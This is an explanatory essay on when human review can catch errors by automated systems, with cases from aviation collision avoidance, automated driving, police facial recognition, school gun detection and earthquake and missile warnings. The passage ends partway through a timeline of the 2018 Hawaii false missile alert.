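Controllers also rely on readback, in which the crew repeats an instruction over the radio. If a pilot has misheard an altitude, the controller can correct it at once. Readback can't reveal that the instruction itself is wrong, because the crew will repeat a wrong instruction just as accurately.

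An aircraft cannot stop safely in flight. Controllers can make it circle or keep other aircraft out of the area, but it has to keep moving and using fuel. Trains can stop, so railway signals can be designed to turn red when equipment fails. In a common design, a weak electric current runs through the rails of an empty section of track and allows the signal to show green. A train's wheels short-circuit the current and turn the signal red, as does a power cut or a broken wire. Traffic lights at a road junction can likewise switch to flashing red in every direction if the equipment detects two conflicting greens.

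### Thirty-five seconds in the cockpit

If controllers miss a conflict, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives the crews another chance. It needs no equipment on the ground. The TCAS computer in each aircraft queries the radio transponders of other aircraft nearby and recalculates every second how long remains until they are closest. For two aircraft on a collision course, this is roughly

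time remaining = distance ÷ closing speed.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Training guidance allows pilots 5 seconds to begin. If both aircraft start at the same height and climb or descend at the required 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 30 seconds, each moves about 750 feet. They then pass about 1,500 feet apart, or slightly less because an aircraft takes a few seconds to reach that rate.

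A controller could hardly do this from the ground. Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the controller in the 2002 accident needed almost 8 seconds to speak his first warning. Before a pilot touched the controls, those two delays alone could use up almost 20 of the 35 seconds.

As the last layer of protection, TCAS catches errors that people have missed. But it still depends on a pilot to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre correctly within seconds.

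### Überlingen: the minutes before

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Air traffic control in Zurich was handling both aircraft, although they were over Germany.

The conflict began more than five minutes earlier. The Boeing climbed to 36,000 feet with the controller's permission and levelled off at 21:29:50 UTC. The Tupolev's crew first called him 21 seconds later and reported the same height. The aircraft were then about 64 miles apart on crossing courses. The BFU calculates that he had until 21:33:49 to order a normal descent and still keep the required 1,000 feet between them. He had more than three and a half minutes to give this routine instruction, and both aircraft were on his radar for most of that time.

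The controller was attending to a delayed Airbus that needed guidance into Friedrichshafen on a different radio frequency, which he could use only from the next workstation. He tried seven times to telephone the airport, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. A system manager and a coordinator had stayed on for the maintenance work, but nobody had explained their role to the controller, so he didn't think of asking them for help.

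The maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert. Based on its settings, the alert would have appeared at around 21:33:00, almost 50 seconds before the deadline for a normal descent. Zurich's rules allowed a controller to work alone only when this alert was operating. A memorandum had announced that controllers would have to use a fallback radar mode, without stating explicitly that they would lose the alert, and the system manager didn't mention the loss when he briefed them.

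### Überlingen: the last two and a half minutes

Other people could see the danger while the controller could not.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:00 | 152 | The Tupolev's crew begins discussing another aircraft on its TCAS display |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | "Traffic, traffic" sounds in both cockpits |
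| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | Zurich's acoustic alarm goes off, but nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
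| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controllers in Karlsruhe had two minutes' warning, during which they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have called the aircraft on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. BFU doubts that calling the aircraft would have helped, partly because nobody knows whether either crew was listening on that frequency. Zurich's main telephones were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller, and he didn't answer the calls that then came through.

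When the controller noticed the conflict, he reacted quickly. He ordered the Tupolev down, repeated the order when the crew didn't reply, and turned back to the Airbus once he saw the Tupolev descending. The readback had confirmed that the crew understood him, but it gave him no information about the Boeing, which was also descending. The Boeing's descent didn't appear on his radar until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS could send its commands to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

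The controller at Überlingen ran out of time because he did not see the conflict soon enough. He could have resolved it with one instruction at any point in those three and a half minutes. By the time he spoke, he could no longer keep the required separation, and his instruction was about to conflict with an automated one.

### Two commands that cancelled each other

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor, who was in charge of the flight, answered that the controller was guiding them down.

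The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. Either command would probably have saved both aircraft if everyone had followed the same one. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's order might also have worked if there had been no TCAS. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level.

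The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. The aircraft's operations manual described controllers' instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow its commands. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were no clearer. One document left pilots free to use their best judgement. Another warned them never to manoeuvre against a TCAS command, but BFU notes that this warning appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

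Russia disputed part of the report, arguing that the crew could not have climbed because the Tupolev was already down to 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above it. He had also placed that traffic on the wrong side. These points help explain why the crew kept descending, but not why it didn't follow the first TCAS command to climb. When TCAS issued that command, the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet, and the controller had not yet given the wrong position.

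Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have prevented the accident, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev down. But if the Boeing's pilots had levelled off because they guessed that the other crew would ignore TCAS, and had guessed wrong, the result could have been just as dangerous. Neither crew could work out in half a minute what the other would do, so they needed a rule that settled it in advance.

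BFU concluded that the only such rule possible was for crews to obey a TCAS command at once and then tell the controller. ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over the controller, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on Code7700, a website for pilots. The rule takes away some of the pilots' discretion, and a pilot may occasionally have information that TCAS lacks. The rule is still worth having, because a pilot who does the opposite of a TCAS command may be flying straight into the path that the system has given the other aircraft.

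Better software could have helped too. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its commands during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending almost side by side, so TCAS never reversed its commands. A modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and Eurocontrol found that the aircraft would then have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the new command.

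The new rule dealt with the last 36 seconds. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, was responsible for the earlier failures. It accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### When the aid misses a conflict

The Zurich controller had lost his visual alert. Controllers can also have trouble when an alert is switched on and nearly always right.

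Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested how well experienced controllers detected conflicts in a simulator, with and without the help of software. The study was prompted by a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, height and speed and take the main responsibility for staying apart. Controllers would have less control over the traffic but would still have to notice conflicts, so they would need software to help. In the first experiment the software was reliable, and the controllers performed better with it and found the work less demanding. In the second it was imperfect, and controllers using it were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working by hand.

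This doesn't mean that the software made the airspace more dangerous overall. Suppose (the figures are invented) that controllers find 90% of conflicts by hand and 99% when the software flags them, but only 60% of the conflicts that it misses. If it misses a share *m* of all conflicts, the share that controllers find is

0.99 × (1 − *m*) + 0.6 × *m*.

This is above 90% as long as *m* is below about 23%. If the software misses 1 conflict in 100, the share of conflicts that nobody finds falls from 10% to about 1.4%, so the centre should use the software.

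As with the doctor and her scan-reading program, though, the better total hides a weakness. Controllers in this example miss 40% of the conflicts that the software misses, four times their miss rate without it. These were experienced controllers in a simulator, so the effect can appear long before anyone loses skill. Visibility is again the first condition to fail, and another minute would help the controller only if she spent it looking for conflicts that the software hadn't flagged.

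### Seconds at the wheel

A driver who supervises an automated car has much less time than a controller. With partial automation, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation, she may do something else until the car signals her to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The time ran from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign in one study, and 19.8 seconds to take over in another that gave them a one-minute countdown.

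Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or other device, or doing something that took their eyes off the road. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

People also seem to use the time they have. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 3.04, though the second group may not have needed that long. A motivated driver watching the road may manage in one second, but other reviews suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7, or about 10. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds and 333 in 10, so it would have to detect the problem that far ahead.

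These averages are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times were more spread out when the mean was longer, so conditions that slow the average driver tend to make some drivers very late. Almost all the studies used simulators, and people responded faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. On a real road, a driver may go months before the first request. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds but swerves into the next lane would still be recorded as having a short takeover time.

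When a distracted driver gets a clear request to take over, time is usually the first condition to fail. She knows from the request that something is wrong, but she may not work out what to do before the car reaches the obstacle. With partial automation there may be no request, so she has to recognise the error herself.

### Eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), an experiment at Volvo Cars, shows how hard that can be, even for someone watching the road. On a test track, 106 drivers used cars with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers covered by the crash figures, 21 (28%) drove into the object while looking at it.

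Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Neither measure prevented the crashes. A car company that monitors its customers' eyes and hands could have recorded these drivers as attentive until they crashed.

The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the experiment to illustrate automation bias. The study explains more specifically that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

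The object was in plain view, but the error, that the car was not going to brake, was not visible at first. For the first few seconds, a car that will brake late looks the same as one that won't brake at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car travels at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) and the object appears 100 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in 25 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 3.75 seconds. Working automation would brake more gently, starting after 2.5 seconds. A driver who waits half a second longer than that before concluding that the automation has failed has 0.75 seconds left to start braking. Even the drivers who braked for the red stop sign took longer than that on average.

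She could avoid this by braking as soon as she saw the object. But then she would also brake for everything the car could have handled, and she would probably stop doing it after a few dozen times. These drivers can't see at first that the car is making an error, and waiting for evidence uses up the time they have left to act. The study recommends designing automation so that it either doesn't rely on the driver or leaves her in no doubt that it does. The first option looks safer, given how little the instructions achieved.

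### Help from a distance

Some driverless cars have nobody at the wheel, but their operators employ remote staff who can look through a car's cameras and send it guidance. Whether these staff are a human backstop depends on Gaube and colleagues' distinction between handover and error detection. In handover, a person takes over when an AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, while error detection requires the person to notice that the system's behaviour is inadequate.

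Self-driving cars that get remote help are well suited to handing decisions to a person. Suppose a car comes to roadworks where a worker is waving traffic across a solid white line. The car stops and sends a request, and an operator 500 kilometres away looks at the picture for half a minute and approves a route. She can take that long because the car can stop safely, which the Tupolev couldn't do. She also knows which car needs help because that car sent the request.

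Errors are much harder to detect at that distance. If the software mistakes a person lying in the road for a shadow, nothing prompts it to stop or request help. Someone responsible for twenty cars would have to be watching the right one at the right moment. A distracted driver inside the car might need ten seconds to respond, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 140 metres in that time. A remote worker also has to wait for the video to reach her. For errors like this, visibility is the first condition to fail, and more staff would help very little unless each of them watched a single car. Even then, they would have a worse view than the Volvo drivers had, and no brake pedal.

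Handover first fails for lack of time, when many cars request help at once. Suppose a power cut darkens a city's traffic lights, 200 cars stop and request help, and ten people each handle one request every 30 seconds. They clear 20 requests a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes. If it has stopped in the middle of a junction, its passengers may be safe, but an ambulance behind it can't get through. The operator can keep spare staff, and can also program the cars to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs so that most never need to request help.

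## Policing: errors the deciding officer may never learn of

A remote operator can take half a minute over a stopped car, and a pilot has about half a minute to avoid a collision. Some police decisions are much slower, and others much faster. A detective can spend weeks investigating before she arrests anyone. An officer who stops a man in the street has a few minutes to find out whether he is the person she wants. If she thinks he is drawing a gun, she may have less than a second to respond. In a laboratory task that the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002, players had 850 milliseconds, or 630 in a harder version, to decide whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object.

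The table grades police decisions by how much of an error people can still undo. The times are rough.

| Decision | Time to check it | Who can see the error | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting someone on a list of wanted people | Days to years | Staff who compare the list with court records | Everything, if they delete the entry before anyone acts on it |
| Stopping someone in the street | Seconds to minutes | The person stopped, and the officer if she can check his identity | He can leave, but the lost time and the fright remain |
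| Arresting a suspect after an investigation | Weeks before the arrest | The suspect, and a detective who checks his alibi | Police can drop the case, but he may already have lost his job |
| Keeping someone in custody overnight | Hours | The detainee, and staff who look into what he tells them | The hours he has not yet served |
| Shooting someone | Under a second | Often nobody until afterwards | Nothing, if the person dies |

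### What an officer learns from a stop

A man whom police stop by mistake usually knows it at once, but he can't correct the error. He can't see the record that led to the stop, and officers may treat walking away as suspicious. The officer who stopped him could correct the error, but she may never learn of it. If she searches him and finds nothing, she can't conclude that the stop was a mistake, because he may have hidden something well, and a search on good grounds can also find nothing.

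Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an officer's searches are baseless, and that she finds something in 5% of those and in 30% of her well-founded searches. When a search finds nothing, the chance that it was baseless rises only from 50% to 58%, so she learns very little from it. Her supervisor could learn much more by adding up the results of many searches. In 200 searches, an officer who always had good grounds would find something about 60 times, and one who never did would find something about 10 times.

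Successful stops also leave better records than mistaken ones. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe six trials of live facial recognition observed by University of Essex researchers. In these trials, cameras scanned passers-by and software compared their faces with a watchlist, usually of wanted people. On one day in Romford, east London, police made eight arrests, but only two followed from the cameras' alerts. In three other cases, officers searched people who had avoided the cameras and arrested them for drug offences. Each of these three arrests supports the belief that people who avoid cameras have something to hide. People who avoided the cameras to protect their privacy, and were carrying nothing illegal, don't appear in the arrest figures.

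### From a deleted record to a death

A wrong watchlist entry is easy to delete, but it stays on the list until somebody does so. In Romford, the system correctly recognised a man whose case the courts had already dealt with. Officers stopped him, learned that he was no longer wanted and let him go. About an hour later he passed the cameras again and set off a second alert, because his entry was still on the list. This time officers left him alone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has since found that the force can also keep images it no longer needs for its other face searches. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the force may keep an image it should delete if staff miss the review that comes before deletion.

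A street stop is harder to undo. At another Romford trial, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. An identity check ended the suspicion by showing that the software had confused him with someone else. But he was visibly distressed, and a campaigner who spoke to his mother said he now had a completely negative view of the police.

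A night in custody harms a person more than a stop does, and after a death, finding the mistake can only help other people. The checks should therefore be strictest before the decisions at the bottom of the table, but those decisions also leave the least time for checking. Much of it has to happen earlier, when someone decides whether to send armed officers and what to tell them.

### Forty-two alerts in London

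In the London trials, an officer in a control room compared the camera image in each alert with the watchlist picture. If she thought the match credible, she radioed a description to colleagues in the street. They stopped the person and checked his identity, usually from a document and sometimes with a fingerprint scanner.

Fussey and Murray counted 42 alerts that officers could have acted on. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The alert was correct for eight of them and wrong for 14.

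This suggests that the officers improved on the software, but not by much. Nobody checked the 16 people they rejected, so some may have been wanted. Even if every rejection was right, the officers caught 16 of the 30 wrong alerts, excluding the four people they lost. On that assumption, 8 of 38 stops (21%) would have found the right person without any review, compared with 36% with it.

The eight correct matches include the man in Romford who was no longer wanted. They also include a man who said the courts had already dealt with the offence he was listed for. Police arrested him for a lesser offence. An officer can't tell that a watchlist entry is out of date by comparing two photographs, however carefully.

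The officers got better at catching wrong alerts. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and didn't reject one until midway through the third trial. At two early briefings, officers had heard that the technology was very accurate or "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. They rejected 16 of the 35 later alerts. If all of those rejections were right, they caught two thirds of the wrong alerts they could have caught.

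They also had very little time. When their colleagues stood near the cameras, a person who set off an alert would walk past them within seconds. When their colleagues stood further away, the control room had longer to decide, but people were easier to lose. Some control-room officers therefore radioed a description before they had decided. Each time, their colleagues tried to stop the person, even if the control room then decided that the match was not credible.

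In the last trial, officers in the street received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and at least five times they made the decisive choice to stop someone. Two of those stops were right and three were wrong, including the schoolboy's. As a second check, officers in the street frequently overruled a decision to leave someone alone but never a decision to stop someone.

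Fussey and Murray also point to the possibility of watching a person discreetly while the control room decides. This would work like a safe stop, since the officers could take longer to decide without losing track of him, and would not have to stop him if they decided against it. But it takes more staff, and it might still fail in a packed Leicester Square.

### The police case

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, now has much better figures. It set out its case in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, after a court held that its policy complied with human rights law. Trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. In the previous year, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The force had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024.

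The force made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the period covered by its annual report, September 2024 to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). There were ten false alerts, and police did not stop four of the people involved, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

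If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were false, whereas nearly two thirds of the identity checks in the Essex study found the wrong person. This large improvement answers much of the earlier criticism, but it doesn't show that officers have become better at spotting the software's errors. They did not stop four of the ten people it wrongly flagged, which is no better than the half or so of errors they may have caught in the trials. The other six went free because officers could check who they were using information the software had not used, just as the payment clerk could use the account holder's name.

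The software's settings probably explain more of the improvement. In the trials, it raised an alert when two faces scored at least 0.55 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The Metropolitan Police now uses a minimum of 0.6 and typically 0.64. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the four trials in Soho and Romford, where officers stopped nine wrong people and eight right ones. A limit of 0.64 would have prevented all nine wrong stops, but it would also have missed five of the eight people on the watchlist. The numbers are small, and scores from today's software may not be comparable. Still, a stricter setting could have prevented more wrong stops than the officers did. Nobody would have noticed the matches it missed, because a wanted person who sets off no alert walks past.

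So few alerts are now false that the force's record is weak evidence of how well its officers would handle a false one. None of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest, but the true rate of arrests after false alerts could still be as high as 22%. An officer who accepted every alert would be right about 99 times in 100, which is how automation bias takes hold. The ICO found that the Metropolitan Police did not refresh its officers' training in live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it. This weakens the claim that trained officers review every alert, though it doesn't show that any officer was untrained.

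The benefit also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and raised one alert, which was false. It also reports the Metropolitan Police's latest yearly totals as 4.2 million faces scanned and more than 1,100 arrests. The force's own statement gave more than three million faces for "last year", perhaps because it covered a different twelve months.

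Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black. Even if 40% of those who passed the cameras were black (a hypothetical figure), chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The force says independent tests found its system balanced across ethnic groups at the settings it uses. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased, but they are a good reason to publish the ethnic breakdown of everyone who passes the cameras, as well as of those who trigger alerts.

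The campaign group Big Brother Watch makes a different objection in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*: most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Flagging such a person is not necessarily a false alert, because a watchlist can include people whom police want to check on for other reasons. The number of false alerts therefore understates how many people officers stop because of the cameras but do not arrest.

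### When police have weeks

Police can also search for a face after a crime. Software compares an image, such as one from a shop's security camera, with stored photographs and returns a list of possible matches. The most serious known errors come from these slower searches, even though a detective has far longer to check the result than an officer beside a camera van.

The cases below are American and come from press reports and court records. The last column lists evidence that police had, or could have obtained, before each case collapsed.

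| Person and place of investigation | Year of arrest | Time in custody | Time until the case was dropped | Evidence of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | 2019 | About 10 days | About 9 months | A receipt placed him some 30 miles away |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | 2020 | 30 hours | 2 weeks | He did not look like the man in the picture |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | 2021 | Over 16 months | Over 2 years | A police video showed an officer steering the witness |
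| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | 2023 | 11 hours | Under a month | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman on the video was not visibly so |
| Trevis Williams, New York | 2025 | Over 2 days | About 3 months | He was about 8 inches taller than the man the victim described |
| Angela Lipps, North Dakota | 2025 | Over 5 months | Over 5 months | Bank records placed her at home in Tennessee |

Lack of time doesn't explain these arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches 15 months after it happened. When detectives questioned him, he held the picture of the thief next to his own face. By his account, one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. He had made the error visible to people with some power to correct it, but they kept him for several more hours.

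Police often checked a face match by showing a witness a row of photographs that included the suspect. But the software searches millions of faces for people who look like the culprit. A witness who sees one of them beside five people chosen in some other way may well pick the lookalike because of the same resemblance that produced the match. In Williams's case, the witness had not been present at the theft and had only watched the shop's video. An alibi or a phone's location is a better check because neither depends on the suspect's appearance. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or put him in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking him to the crime.

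These six cases can't show how often such arrests happen. They became known because the suspects found lawyers or reporters, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never appear on any list. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported on eight wrongful arrests that followed face searches and found that police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis.

British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year. Government inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds of respondents to a Home Office survey could not recall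 any facial recognition training in the past year. Having weeks to check a match does not help if the officer believes it needs no further checking.

### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent hasty acceptance of matches from systems that identify people at a distance. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital, which explains the Act's aims, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs can be enough to record the two checks.

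The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who he claims to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with his own passport. A wider exception lets police and migration, border and asylum authorities act without a second person's check where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A government can therefore remove the safeguard for the officials most likely to detain someone. Other parts of the Act still ban most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people or for suspects in listed serious crimes, and forbid police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

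How much a second person helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. In one London trial, officers settled on a policy of stopping the person whenever they disagreed. The AI Act instead requires both people to agree. Suppose (with invented figures) that the software raises 100 alerts, 20 right and 80 wrong, and that each officer independently accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. If one officer's acceptance is enough, they will stop about 20 people correctly and 60 wrongly. If both must accept, they will stop about 16 correctly and 20 wrongly.

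Real officers would probably do less well under the second policy, since two people looking at the same pair of blurred pictures tend to make the same mistakes. Under this two-person rule, officers would also have missed the day's only confirmed match at a trial in Soho. One officer decided that the match was not credible because the two faces differed in age, but her colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be wanted.

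### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was waiting outside the school for a lift home after football practice, holding a crumpled crisp packet. Omnilert's software, which searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged him.

Three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) identifies them as the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police. The update gives this timeline.

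| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The three reviewers examine it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

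Allen said about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him. They handcuffed and searched him, then let him go. The officers looked together at the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

The human check worked. Reviewers cancelled the alert at least 11 minutes before the principal made her call, which left plenty of time to act on the cancellation. But 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone, which according to the investigation can cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. She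 tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

School officials at first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified their account. Administrators are supposed to contact the central safety staff, who alone decide whether to call the police. The other recipients get alerts only for their information. In practice, any of them could set off an armed response, much as one officer's acceptance was enough in the London van. If each of a dozen recipients independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one would do so is 46%.

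The error also became harder to see as people passed it on. The principal had a picture she could have shown someone else, but the officers who came had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Their department defended the response as proportionate to the information they had. That defense is fair for the officers who responded but weaker for the department, because one of the three reviewers worked with the county police and ten people there had received the alert. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

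Failure to pass information on to armed officers has had far worse results. In Cleveland in November 2014, a caller told the emergency services that someone in a park was pointing a gun that was "probably fake", but the dispatcher did not pass on that detail. Within two seconds of arriving, an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun, who died the next day. Two seconds was too short for any check at the scene, but the dispatcher had several minutes to pass on the caller's doubt.

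After the Kenwood incident, the school system retrained its administrators and police partners. The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. Cutting the number of recipients looks the most reliable of these, because a principal who never receives an unconfirmed alert can't pass it on. But she would learn of a real gunman a minute or two later, and if the reviewers wrongly cancelled a real alert, nobody else could object. The school system could avoid most of these drawbacks by sending her the alert at once but routing any police call about it through the reviewers, who would know whether they had cancelled it.

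## Crisis response: warnings, emergency calls and epidemics

A police officer who doubts a face match can usually let the person go without doing serious harm. An emergency manager who doubts a flood warning has no similarly safe choice. People may drown if she delays a real warning to check it, while a false alarm at night wakes people needlessly and may make fewer of them respond to the next one. Her information is also out of date, because instruments and witnesses take time to report.

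Human review of a warning therefore has a cost, which depends on how quickly the warning loses its value. Suppose that a share *g* of a system's alerts are genuine, that a genuine alert does *B* units of good if it goes out at once, and that a false one does *C* units of harm. A reviewer stops a share *r* of the false alerts and lets all the genuine ones through, but her delay wastes a share *w* of the good they do. Her review is worthwhile if

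(1 − *g*) × *r* × *C* > *g* × *w* × *B*.

In an earthquake, *w* can reach 1 within seconds, but in a flood or an epidemic it grows over minutes, hours or days.

### An earthquake that didn't happen

ShakeAlert, an earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects an earthquake near its source and automatically warns people further away before the shaking reaches them. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, ShakeAlert (2024) logged the first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so by then it had covered about 57 kilometres. A town 100 kilometres away had about 12 seconds left, minus the time the message took to reach people's phones. If someone had spent 15 seconds reviewing the alert before it was sent, the strong shaking would have reached the town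 first.

On 4 December 2025, the ShakeAlert system sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to false signals from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of the same communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an earthquake. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a built-up area. The software's safeguards against such signals did not prevent the alert.

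A human reviewer would probably have approved the alert too, because in the first few seconds she would have had only the same five signals. Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025) reports that police near the supposed epicentre had felt nothing. That was the best evidence against the earthquake, but she could not have learned it in time.

Even a perfect reviewer would rarely be worth the delay. If 95% of alerts are genuine (an invented figure) and review uses up all the warning time, review is worthwhile only if a false alert does more than 19 times as much harm as a genuine one does good. Most people who receive a false alert are frightened and take cover for a minute. Review could be worthwhile if the alert also shut down a factory that takes days to restart. False alerts can also make people slower to respond to the next one, though Coast FM reported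 that this was believed to be the system's first entirely false alert.

USGS is now changing how the software handles false signals, but it still intends to require extremely rapid detection. The software may be able to wait longer before alerting people farther away. The false alert also reached people around San Francisco, about 290 kilometres away, where shaking would have taken over 80 seconds to arrive, so the software could have waited to see whether seismometers along the way registered anything. People would still make the important decisions, but months ahead, when they choose how much evidence the software needs before it sends an alert.

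### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to take shelter immediately. An exercise had gone wrong, and no missile was coming. The table is based on a timeline from the Congressional Research Service (2018).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The agency sends the alert to phones, televisions and radios |
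| 8:10 | Agency officials receive the alert on their own phones and start to cancel it |
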